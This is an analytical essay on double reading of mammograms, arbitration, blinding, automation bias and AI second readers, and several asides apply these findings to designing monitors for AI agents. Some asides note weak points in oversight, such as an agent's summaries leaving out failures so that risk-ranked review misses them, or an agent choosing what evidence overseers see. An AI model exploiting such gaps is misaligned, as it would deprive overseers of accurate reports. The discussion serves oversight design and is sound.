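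The last column assumes that the second reader is as sensitive as the first. The English rows are approximate, because a few of the interval cancers were in women whom the programme had recalled and then cleared. Norwegian data give a similar estimate by a different calculation. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) counted 911 interval cancers and 3,024 screen-detected cancers, 697 of which only one of the two readers had flagged. If first and second readers each flagged half of the 697, the second reader caught roughly 28% of the cancers the first reader missed.

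A reasonable estimate is that, in modern screening, a second expert who sees the same images catches between a quarter and a third of the first expert's misses. This is less than half the share they would catch if the two experts' misses were independent.

Quinn and colleagues have counts that show the dependence directly. Among women with cancer who had attended screening before, second readers flagged 92% of those whom the first reader had flagged, but only 12% of those whom the first reader had passed. With independent readers, both figures would have been about 52%. The 12% is too pessimistic as a catch rate, because the study also counts cancers that turned up at the next screen three years later, and many of those won't have been on the image yet. (All the English figures here come from one trial, CO-OPS, so they don't confirm one another.)

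The 13% in the study by Duijm and colleagues is harder to explain by invisible cancers alone. In that programme, pairs of radiographers, who take the images, also examined every mammogram and noted anything suspicious, but the radiologists couldn't see those notes when they read the images. The radiographers flagged 87 of the cancers that the first radiologist had missed, more than twice as many as the second radiologist added. So at least 31% of the missed cancers had shown signs that someone could see at the time. In 27 of the 87 cases, nobody acted on the radiographers' suspicion, and the cancer was found later.

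The radiographers weren't better readers overall. Acting on all their flags would have meant about 760 extra referrals, compared with about 130 for the second radiologist. But their threshold for flagging was much lower, their training was different, and they formed their opinions before any radiologist had given one. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion but tried not to look. It's hard to say how much each difference mattered. Someone choosing a monitor for an AI agent has a similar choice between a second expert of the same kind and a checker that has a different background and flags more readily. These figures are some reason to consider the second kind of monitor, if someone has time to sort through the false alarms.

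The choice of second reader also matters. The eight radiologists' sensitivities ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and length of screening experience did not predict how many cancers they detected. Two specialised breast radiologists made 25 of the 37 extra detections.

### How many of the misses were visible

Newer reviews found, as the English programme's own did, that most interval cancers did not look suspicious on the earlier mammogram, though their numbers depend heavily on how they define "visible".

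A blinded design is the most useful for this purpose, because a reviewer who knows where a tumour later appeared can usually find something suspicious in the earlier image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists the earlier mammograms of Swiss women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones, without saying which were which. The radiologists jointly decided that the earlier mammograms had warranted further tests in 37 (31%) of the 119 interval cancers analysed.

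But the 37 cancers that the paper calls "potentially missed" include two different kinds of failure. At the original screening, readers had already taken 23 of them to a consensus discussion, and 15 of those had gone on to further tests that found no cancer. The other 14, or 12% of the 119 interval cancers, looked suspicious in the review, but nobody had discussed them at the time. An extra reader could have helped with those 14. For the other 23, a reader had already flagged the images, and the failure came later, in the discussion or the further tests.

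Reviewers who know the outcome report a wide range of figures:

- Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 Norwegian cases. The reviewers called 17% obvious misses and found subtle signs that would not necessarily justify a recall in another 22%. In 20% they saw only non-specific signs, and in 41% nothing that warranted a recall. The paper cites earlier reviews that put the share of reader errors anywhere from 4% to 40%.
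- *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* (2025) covers 476 British cases. Reviewers could see something at the site in 59% of them, but it looked suspicious in only 5% and showed minimal signs in 25%. In the remaining 29% it looked normal or benign.
- *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (2026) classed 12.9% of its British cases as missed and gives a figure of about 20% for the UK programme.

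These estimates allow a rough correction to the catch rates. If the Swiss figure of 31% held for the 162 Dutch interval cancers in the study by Coolen and colleagues, about 50 of them would have been visible. The first readers would then have missed 138 visible cancers, of which the second readers caught 82, or 59%. The first readers would have found 82% of all visible cancers, so if the two readers' misses were independent, the second readers' expected catch rate would also be 82%. With this correction, the correlation between the two readers' misses falls from about 0.54 to about 0.27.

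This calculation mixes data from two countries and different equipment, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight. The catch rate would be 71% if 17% were visible, and 45% if 59% were. Still, a second radiologist seems to catch roughly half to two-thirds of the misses that a radiologist could have caught, and about half of the correlation between the readers seems to come from cancers that neither could have seen. The rest presumably comes from cancers that are visible but hard for everyone to spot.

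*Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* compares cancers that only one of two readers caught with interval cancers, using data from a trial in Oslo. Looking back at the cancers that one reader had missed, reviewers judged 88% "actionable" on ordinary mammograms, meaning that readers should have detected them, and 95% on tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. For interval cancers, the figures were 12% and 25%. This suggests that second readers mostly catch cancers that the other reader should have detected.

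In the same trial, screening with tomosynthesis found 55 cancers that both readers of the ordinary mammograms had missed. Some of that gain came from having more people look. But for 28 of the 55, reviewers saw nothing actionable on the ordinary mammogram even when they knew about the cancer. Without the better evidence from tomosynthesis, extra readers would probably have missed most of those 28.

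The Swiss method would be easier to apply to AI oversight than any of the numbers. An organisation could collect agent failures discovered some other way, mix their logs with logs of successful runs, and ask reviewers which runs they would have stopped. The share of failures they flagged would be an estimate of how much a second reviewer of the same logs could add. The estimate would probably be too high, since the collection would leave out failures that nobody discovered.

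### Why the extra cancers are smaller

The cancers that only a second reader finds tend to be less dangerous than the rest. In the English cohort, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the cancers that first readers found. The invasive ones were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm across compared with 16.7 mm for first readers. A tumour's grade measures how abnormal its cells look and roughly indicates how fast it is likely to grow. Yee reports that 14.9% of the invasive cancers that only second readers found were in the highest grade, compared with 20.9% for first readers.

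In the Norwegian data, cancers that only one reader flagged were also smaller than those both flagged (a median of 11 mm against 14 mm) and had spread to the lymph nodes less often. In the study by Coolen and colleagues, 59% of the invasive cancers that second readers added were in the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those that first readers found. The other differences in that study could have been due to chance.

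This is partly because the first reader rarely misses a large, bright mass, so the ones left for the second reader to find are mostly faint or ambiguous. Growth rate probably matters too. A slow-growing tumour may stay barely visible for years, while a fast-growing one passes through that stage quickly and may do so between two screens.

The main objection to counting extra cancers as a benefit is that some would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one of these (overdiagnosis) exposes her to surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. If the extra cancers that second readers find are mainly of this kind, a higher detection rate is a harm.

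Estimates of overdiagnosis differ, and they concern screening as a whole. *Screening Reduces Breast Cancer Deaths, at the Cost of Overdiagnosis* reports that a British expert review in 2012 concluded that screening leads to about three overdiagnosed cancers for each death it prevents. More recent English work is more encouraging. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS breast screening programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis*, if follow-up had ended at age 70, nearly 1% of screened women would have been counted as overdiagnosed. Seven more years of follow-up showed that three-quarters of these apparent overdiagnoses were cancers that screening had found early.

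Overdiagnosis is probably more common among the second reader's finds than among the first reader's, because more of them are DCIS or low-grade tumours. But of the 82 cancers that Dutch second readers added, 61 were invasive, and 11 of those had already spread to lymph nodes. Taylor-Phillips later led POSTBOx, a study of this question, which the Health Research Authority's *Second film-readers and Test threshold relaxation in Breast Screening* describes as an evaluation of patient outcomes from second readers and lower thresholds. For now, the catch rates above should be read as upper limits on the benefit, because they count every extra cancer as a corrected error.

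The cancers that both readers miss tend to be more dangerous than those that only one misses. Among the Norwegian interval cancers that both readers had passed, 41% were in the highest grade and 40% had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 13% and 16% of the screen-detected cancers that only one reader had flagged. Some of this gap arises because interval cancers have had longer to grow and spread by the time of diagnosis. Even so, a second reader seems to help most with slower cancers and least with fast ones. Scoring an AI monitor by the number of faults it catches could be misleading for the same reason, if minor faults are easier to spot than serious ones.

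### When the second reader can see the first decision

Radiologists call repeating a colleague's mistake "alliterative error", a term M. J. Smith used in 1967. One reader wrongly reports a finding, or misses one, and the next reader reaches the same conclusion partly because the first one did.

Cooper and colleagues used the CO-OPS data to test whether seeing the first reader's decision influenced the second reader. The reporting software hid that decision for 34% of the women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see the decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. At a woman's first screen, the estimated chance that the second reader would then recall her was 2.33% with the decision hidden and 2.32% with it visible.

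The asymmetry makes sense because a recall gives the second reader more information than a pass. First readers pass about 95% of women, so a recall is rare and suggests that something on the image is worth worrying about. Taking a colleague's suspicion seriously isn't irrational. But most English services send only disagreements to arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall prevents the arbitration that might have cancelled it.

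If that is what happens, blinding should reduce false alarms and leave the number of missed cancers about the same. The English results fit this. The final recall rate was 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without, and 22.1% of recalled women had cancer with blinding, compared with 20.6% without. Sensitivity was nearly the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

However, these comparisons are mostly between different centres, which may differ in other ways. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), which suggests that the centres do differ. That gap is more than half the size of the gap between blinded and unblinded second readers. Cooper and colleagues adjusted for centre, reader and age, and they found a similar effect on recall in six centres that used both methods. But readers in those centres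 could choose whether to hide the first opinion, so the choice may have depended on who was reading. The finding that second readers are swayed by recalls is better supported than the finding that blinding improves the programme, because a centre with generally cautious readers should differ after passes as well as after recalls, and these centres didn't.

Differences between centres are less of a problem in a Dutch comparison, because the radiologists alternated between blinded and non-blinded reading from month to month. Cooper and colleagues report that sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without, and that interval cancers fell from 2.1 per 1,000 screens without blinding to 1.5 with it. The fall in interval cancers is more persuasive than the rise in sensitivity, because it can't come from overdiagnosis. Blinding also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%, whereas in England it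 was associated with a lower recall rate.

The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, which helps explain the difference in recall. A second reader's doubts about a recall could never cancel it, so blinding could change the outcome only by making second readers more willing to flag women whom the first reader had passed. Apparently it did, which means that the Dutch second readers had been deferring to the first reader's passes. The English data show no sign of that. One guess is that challenging a colleague's pass is easier when an arbitrator will settle the matter than when your own word is enough to recall the woman. Cooper and colleagues say their results don't carry over to programmes that recall every disagreement.

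Blinding may also explain some of the rise in the catch rate from 13% to 33% between the two Dutch cohorts, which came from the same region. But the programme had also moved from film to digital images, and first readers' recall rate had risen from 1.2% to 3.0%.

The cautious lesson for people who run several AI monitors in sequence is to record each monitor's verdict before showing it the others'. Separate tests would be needed to find out which way a language model leans after seeing an earlier verdict, and radiologists in two neighbouring countries already seem to differ in this.

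### Deferring to a more experienced reader

Second readers also respond to who made the first decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* analysed 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in the north-east of Scotland, who had between 1 and 20 years of experience. Second readers could look up the first reader's identity and opinion. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced of the two than when the second reader was.

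If a senior and a junior radiologist judged independently, they should agree about equally often whichever of them read first. But for four of the ten readers with enough data, agreement with the same partners differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second. This is evidence that one reader's judgment influenced the other's.

The study found no relation between a pair's level of agreement and its cancer detection rate or recall rate. This is only weak reassurance, because the 712 cancers were spread over 81 pairs of readers, about nine per pair, and the analysis did not include interval cancers, where the harm from a lost second opinion would appear. The study also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which Quinn and colleagues consider unsuitable for screening, and its records don't show which second readers actually looked.

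Deferring may even be sensible for junior readers, who will often make fewer mistakes by following a senior colleague than by insisting on their own view. But the programme then gets something closer to one opinion than two. The paper suggests letting newly qualified readers start as unblinded second readers so that they can learn from the first reader's decisions. That seems a reasonable way to train them, but a service that does it shouldn't count those readings as full checks.

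### Using AI to decide which scans get two readers

Reading every mammogram twice takes a lot of specialist time, and nearly all second readings change nothing. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether software could identify the scans that were worth reading twice. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

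*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), which also reports a 44% reduction in reading workload.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
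| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether fewer second readings would make interval cancers more common, with 20% as the largest acceptable increase. The observed rate was 12% lower in the AI arm, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arm passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The interval-cancer figures alone don't establish that, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

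The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should give the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, but adding the first two rows of the table gives 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. About 1.2 women in every 1,000 therefore had a cancer diagnosed with AI support that would not have been diagnosed under standard reading, either at screening or in the following two years. If all the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen to about 0.4 per 1,000 instead of 1.55.

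Those additional cancers could be early diagnoses that will benefit patients later, or some of them could be overdiagnosed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) favours the first explanation, since most of them were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Those features are encouraging, but a slow tumour that would never have caused harm could also have them. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screens would be better evidence that the software had found the additional cancers early.

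MASAI is strong evidence that a programme with software of this quality can drop many of its second readings without a large increase in interval cancers. It doesn't compare one reader with two, because a radiologist who read a low-risk scan alone still had a kind of second opinion from the software. The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing which scans get a second reading from the effect of the decision support. How radiologists behave when the software is wrong is a separate problem that belongs with disputes between readers and AI.

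Concentrating review on risky cases is attractive for AI oversight too, because nobody can read everything an agent does. In MASAI, though, the risk score came from the full mammogram, the same evidence the radiologists used. If an overseer ranks an agent's tasks by a score computed from the agent's own summaries, a task whose summary leaves out a failure will look low-risk and get the least attention.

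## Breaking ties between readers, and between a reader and an AI

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, a single third reader or a group settles the case. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, use "consensus" to mean that a group discusses the case until all its members are willing to support one decision. Some services combine the two methods.

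Norway uses consensus. As Martiniussen and colleagues describe it, two radiologists each score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a meeting. If they can't agree there, they consult a third radiologist. In a Dutch study, *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (2004), a panel of three radiologists took the disputes that the two readers couldn't settle. Hackney and colleagues report that the readers settled 45% of their disputes by talking, and that the panel recalled a woman if any member wanted to.

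A panel's voting rule can matter more than its size. Suppose each member, judging independently, would recall 60% of the women with disputed readings who have cancer and 30% of those who don't. A single arbitrator would have those same rates. Three members voting by majority would recall 65% and 22%. If one vote out of three were enough for a recall, they would recall 94% and 66%, so the panel would remove few false alarms.

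Arbitrators usually have at least as much evidence as the readers they are judging. According to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), an English panel can look up both readers' decisions, their written opinions and any diagrams on which they marked a suspicious area. Public Health England asks arbitrators to read more than 5,000 films a year and to take part in assessment clinics, where they learn which suspected cancers are real. These requirements are based on expert opinion.

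Some services prefer a panel because they expect it to miss fewer cancers than one person. Hackney and colleagues found no evidence that it does. One dominant member can decide for everyone, and members sometimes change their judgment to match what they think the others want to hear. One team in the review avoided discussing disputed cases so that no reader could overrule another.

### What arbitration saves and what it costs

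In the English cohort of 805,206 women, arbitration lowered the recall rate from 6.19% to 4.08%, which spared about 17,000 women a recall. Some of them presumably had cancer, but *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* counts only the cancers that screening found.

*Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 screenings in Norway's screening programme. Consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 of them, and 117 of these women later had an interval cancer, about one for every 345 dismissals. These made up 6.5% of all the programme's interval cancers. Over the same period, screening found 1,326 cancers in women whom only one radiologist had flagged.

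The 117 interval cancers among the dismissed women include some that were unrelated to what the consensus meeting discussed and would have occurred anyway. Norwegian women whom both readers passed had interval cancers at a rate of 1.7 per 1,000. At that rate, the 40,312 dismissed women would have had about 69, so they had about 48 more than expected. But the 117 leaves out cancers that were found at the next screen and that a recall might have found two years earlier.

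Martiniussen and colleagues counted both kinds in a later group of women with digital mammograms. Of the 30,242 women whom consensus dismissed, 117 had an interval cancer (coincidentally the same number as in the earlier study) and another 277 had a cancer found at the next screen. About half of the interval cancers were of the highest grade and 42% had reached the lymph nodes, similar to the proportions for interval cancers in women whom both readers had passed.

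These counts also give a rough estimate of how often consensus upholds a justified lone flag, and upholding is the last of the three steps that a successful check needs. Consensus recalled 697 women with cancer whom only one radiologist had flagged. It dismissed the lone flags of another 340 women, whose cancer was found before or at the next screen. If all 340 flags pointed at the cancer, consensus upheld 67% of the justified lone flags. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 340 flags will have been for something harmless elsewhere in the breast, and some of the cancers will have been too small to see.

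Dismissals may be riskier in Britain, where a case usually reaches arbitration only if a reader wanted to recall the woman. Martiniussen and colleagues cite a British study in which 6.1 to 7.7 per 1,000 dismissed women had an interval cancer, compared with 2.9 per 1,000 women whom both readers passed. At those rates, 100 to 130 of the 17,000 women in the English cohort would have had an interval cancer, including about 50 expected anyway. On that estimate, English arbitration avoids roughly 200 to 300 recalls for each additional interval cancer.

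Better evidence would need complete follow-up of the women whom arbitrators dismiss, and few studies have it. One study that Hackney and colleagues reviewed had no follow-up for 58% of these women. Local audits mostly describe the women who were recalled. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports that third readers in and around Coventry recalled 27% of 5,635 disputed cases, and that 8.4% of those recalled had cancer. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that consensus meetings at one unit in Northern Ireland recalled 38% of 815 women, and that 13% of those recalled had cancer. The higher figures in Northern Ireland don't show that the meetings did better than the third readers, because readers at the two units may have disagreed about different kinds of cases, and neither set of figures includes the cancers among the women sent home.

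Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting dismissed women back after one year instead of two. This would make the dismissal provisional, but would also mean more screening and more false alarms. Something similar would take little effort in AI oversight. A supervisor who rejects a monitor's objection to what an agent did could schedule a second look for when the results of the agent's work are known.

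### An AI as the second reader

Warren and colleagues tested how arbitrators behave when one of the two readers is an AI. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and excluded about 4,400, mostly because the software couldn't process their images. For the rest, they paired the original first reader's decision with either the original second reader's decision (the human arm) or the output of an AI system made by Google (the AI arm). Several of the paper's authors work for Google.

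Twenty-two mammography readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases in pairs, and their decisions did not affect any woman's care. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader had flagged. The pairs had to review the current and earlier mammograms before they saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks.

Follow-up lasted 39 months, so Warren and colleagues could count both interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen, to see whether the AI could have found them earlier. The table shows how many women each arm flagged before and after arbitration, calculated from the published percentages.

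| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and the human arm 15.4%. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, discarding most of the AI's early warnings. The final result was still respectable, with sensitivity of 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity of 96.8% and 96.5%. Sensitivity looks low because the count includes cancers that surfaced up to three years later. The AI arm was not worse by more than five percentage points on either measure, which was the trial's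 test.

In the AI arm, arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms and 117 correct flags, or 33 false alarms for each correct flag lost. (The match with the earlier 117 is a coincidence.) In the human arm, it removed about 2,300 false alarms and 56 correct flags, or about 42 for each. Either trade might be worth making, even though a needless recall does much less harm than a delayed diagnosis.

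The arbitrators could tell little about the cancers that surfaced later, though this isn't visible in the totals. In the AI arm, they dismissed 75% of the flags on women with those cancers and 73% of the flags on women without cancer. In the human arm, they dismissed 59% and 60%. They would have done about as well on these cases by dismissing the same share of flags at random. But they dismissed only 7% of the flags on cancers that the original screen found.

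Selection explains part of this. A cancer that surfaced later is, almost by definition, one that the original readers or arbitrators found unconvincing, and new arbitrators with similar training and standards would probably find it unconvincing too. But the new arbitrators didn't always agree with the original decisions. Even in the human arm, they dismissed 26 cancers that the original screen had found and recalled 21 women whose cancers had surfaced later.

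A companion study shows how misleading the results would have been without arbitrators. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British services. On its own, the AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers. When Kelly and colleagues replaced one of the two human readers with the AI and counted cancers before arbitration, detection rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. In Warren and colleagues' study, the gain before arbitration was also about 17%. After people had arbitrated, the gain was under 3%, which could easily be due to chance.

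People who test AI monitors can make the same mistake by counting every correct alarm as an error caught. If an alarm has no effect until a person believes it, the test needs to include that person.

The AI cut the number of ordinary screen readings by 46%, after accounting for the cases it couldn't read. But it disagreed with first readers more often than human second readers had, so arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 36% and 44% respectively.

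### Why readers overruled the AI when it was right

Arbitrators in the AI arm dismissed 117 correct flags. The AI had raised 93 of them, and the first reader alone had raised the other 24. Of the 93 women whose AI flags were dismissed, 13 had cancers found at the original screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screen.

"Correct" here means only that the AI flagged a woman who turned out to have cancer. Experts who took no part in the arbitration marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of these cases, the cancer along with other areas in 20, one cancer but not a second in 4, and the wrong place in 36.

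Two readers who examined the wrong place and saw harmless tissue had judged that spot correctly. If they had recalled the woman anyway, the clinic might have found the cancer while looking for something else, but nobody can know how often. It seems fairer to count about half of the 93 as clear cases of wrongful overruling. Even in some of those, the AI's false marks made it hard to believe. It averaged 1.27 marks on areas without cancer across the 93 cases, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

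Each side also had information that the other lacked. The arbitrators could see a woman's previous mammograms, which the AI doesn't use. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all women sent to arbitration in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen no change since the last screen, or may have discounted the AI because they knew it hadn't made the comparison. An area that looks the same after three years is usually harmless, so the earlier images probably helped the arbitrators dismiss many false alarms, but they may have misled them in some of these 93 cases.

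Kelly and colleagues have results that fit this explanation. At a woman's first screen, when nobody has earlier images, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first human readers 11.8%, and the AI found slightly more cancers. At later screens, the AI still found the most cancers but also recalled the most women. The AI seems to do best against people when they lose their extra evidence. (Women at their first screen are also younger, so age may explain part of the difference.)

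The arbitrators could not see the AI's confidence in its findings. The system calculates a score for each area it marks, but the display showed only boxes around the areas that passed the threshold, so a barely suspicious area looked the same as a highly suspicious one. The AI also gave no reasons for its marks. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it was unreliable when earlier images were available, and twelve said it flagged too many calcifications, small mineral deposits that are often harmless.

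The arbitrators had reason to be cautious. The AI flagged 3,124 women who had no cancer, and arbitrators rightly overruled it on 2,307 of them, about 25 correct overrulings for each of the 93 mistaken ones. A reader who sees mostly false alarms will reasonably come to doubt the next flag, and nothing on the screen helped these readers pick out the real cancers.

Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI earlier images, reducing its false marks, and showing readers a confidence level for each area and the type of abnormality suspected. Other options include sending women straight to recall when the AI is very confident, and telling readers afterwards which of its flags turned out to be cancer. Most of these proposals try to supply the missing information before anyone decides, which seems right for AI oversight as well. But the arbitrators could look at the place the AI had marked, while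 an overseer with only an agent's report often can't inspect what it describes and would have to take a confidence level on trust too.

### Following an AI that is wrong

Readers can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

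The arbitrators in London seem to have had the opposite problem, at least with the AI's false alarms. They upheld only about a quarter of these, and the AI arm ended with slightly fewer needless recalls than the human arm. Several differences between the studies could explain this, though neither study can show which of them mattered. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment worked alone, had just seen ten correct suggestions, and saw each new suggestion while they were deciding. The London readers worked in pairs, looked at the images first, and knew they were settling disputes, most of which turned out to involve healthy women.

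An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something, and the London results are less reassuring on this point. In the AI arm, the AI or the first reader had flagged 349 of the 352 cancers found at the original screen. The AI had flagged about 332 of them, so the first reader alone had flagged about 17. Arbitrators dismissed 24 of the 349, including 13 that the AI had flagged, so the other 11 must have been among those 17. When only the first reader had flagged one of these cancers, the arbitrators therefore sided with the AI about two times in three.

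This could be automation bias, but 17 cases are very few. Cancers that an AI marks as normal may also be faint, so arbitrators might have dismissed many of them without knowing the AI's result. A direct test would show the same disputed cases to two sets of arbitrators and tell only one set that the AI had marked them as normal.

One proposed remedy is for the AI to indicate when readers shouldn't rely on it. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system presented at a radiology conference in 2026. It sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, in which it advises radiologists to use their own judgment. Average sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with a standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly.

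That is a large improvement, but the test was very different from ordinary screening. Only 66.4% of the cases that unassisted readers passed were free of cancer, whereas in a real programme the figure is above 99%. Roughly half of the test cases must therefore have had cancer, and readers who expect cancer that often may behave differently from readers who expect it in one case in a hundred. The results are also averages over all cases, so they don't show what happened when the system put a wrong prediction in one of its reliable zones, where automation bias would do most harm. Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School, one of the researchers, says larger studies are needed.

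The remedies for distrust and for excessive trust can work against each other. Seeing the AI's confidence level might have persuaded the London arbitrators to uphold more of its correct flags, but it could equally persuade them to accept a mistake that came with a high confidence level. Confidence levels help only if they are accurate, and their accuracy can change when the software moves to a new setting. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect any decisions. They had set its threshold using images from 2016, and had to adjust it because in the first weeks on images from 2023 the AI flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice as many as the first human readers did. A radiologist who had learned how far to trust the AI on the older images would have had to relearn this on the newer ones.

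An overseer of AI should probably form a view of the evidence before seeing a monitor's verdict, as the London readers did. This offers less protection if the monitor or the agent also chooses which evidence the overseer sees.

### What the EDITH trial could settle

Neither Warren and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues let the AI affect any woman's care. Recalls in the London study were hypothetical. The study counted a success when arbitrators recalled a woman whose cancer had surfaced later, although a clinic might have examined her and found nothing. The EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) trial will test AI in routine British screening. It began in November 2026 and will run at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

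The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women in three groups. In the first group, two people read each woman's mammograms, as they do now. In the second, an AI replaces the second reader. In the third, an AI reads each scan first, and its score determines whether one person or two read it, as in MASAI. The readers know the AI's result, and the scans with the very highest scores always go to arbitration, all of which is done by people.

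EDITH will assign each clinic day to one of three groups, and every centre will run all three. This avoids the differences between centres that made the English figures on blinding hard to interpret. However, the same readers may work in all three groups, and habits they learn from the AI could carry over to the days without it. During a short introductory period, two people will also read as usual but can consult the AI's results. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that this period is partly meant to let readers get used to the results. What they learn about the AI's reliability in those weeks could influence how they treat its flags later.

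The researchers will consider an AI group meaningfully better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than the first group. They will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. The London results suggest that whether the second group finds that many more cancers could depend on the arbitrators. The AI arm there flagged about 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 women than the human arm, but arbitration reduced the difference to 0.2. If EDITH's arbitrators are as sceptical, replacing the second reader will probably save work without finding many more cancers. That would still help a service short of radiologists, although the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more of them.

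A disappointing detection rate in the second group would have at least two possible explanations. The AI's additional flags might be wrong, or the arbitrators might have dismissed correct ones. EDITH will record how often cases go to arbitration, how readers behave and how many interval cancers follow. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would have to trace the women whom the AI flagged and the arbitrators sent home. The main analysis will come too early for that, before the interval cancers are known. A final analysis will follow once all the women have had a second screen or more than three years of follow-up.

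## Checkers who work from the specialist's own account

In some American teaching clinics, the rules let a senior doctor supervise simple visits without seeing the patient. The trainee examines the patient and presents the case to the senior doctor, and the two agree on a plan. A second reader of a mammogram can look at a part of the image that the first reader skipped, but a supervisor who only hears the trainee's account can't examine what the trainee skipped.

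In *Supervision in the outpatient clinic*, Gennis and Gennis (1993) measured how supervisors' judgments changed after they saw the patient themselves. Supervisors in a teaching clinic listened to the trainee's presentation and recorded their view of the diagnosis, the treatment, the severity of the illness and the trainee's performance. Then they examined the patient and recorded their views again. Because each supervisor judged the same case twice, differences between supervisors or between patients can't explain the changes.

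After examining the patients, the supervisors judged them to be more seriously ill and rated the trainees lower. They often changed the diagnosis or the treatment plan. They considered seeing the patient valuable for management in 27% of cases and for teaching in 18%. Seeing patients also doubled supervision time.

The 27% reflects the supervisors' own opinions of how useful their visits were, and some of their revisions may have come simply from spending longer on the case. Kilminster and Jolly's (2000) review, *Effective supervision in clinical practice settings*, describes what appears to be this study as strong evidence for direct supervision, but adds that it was not a randomised trial and that the changes in treatment were often minor. The 27% is therefore closer to the share of cases in which the presentation left out something the supervisor thought mattered for treatment than to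 an error-catching rate. At that rate, a supervisor who saw every patient would make nearly four visits for each one that seemed worth making for the patient's sake.

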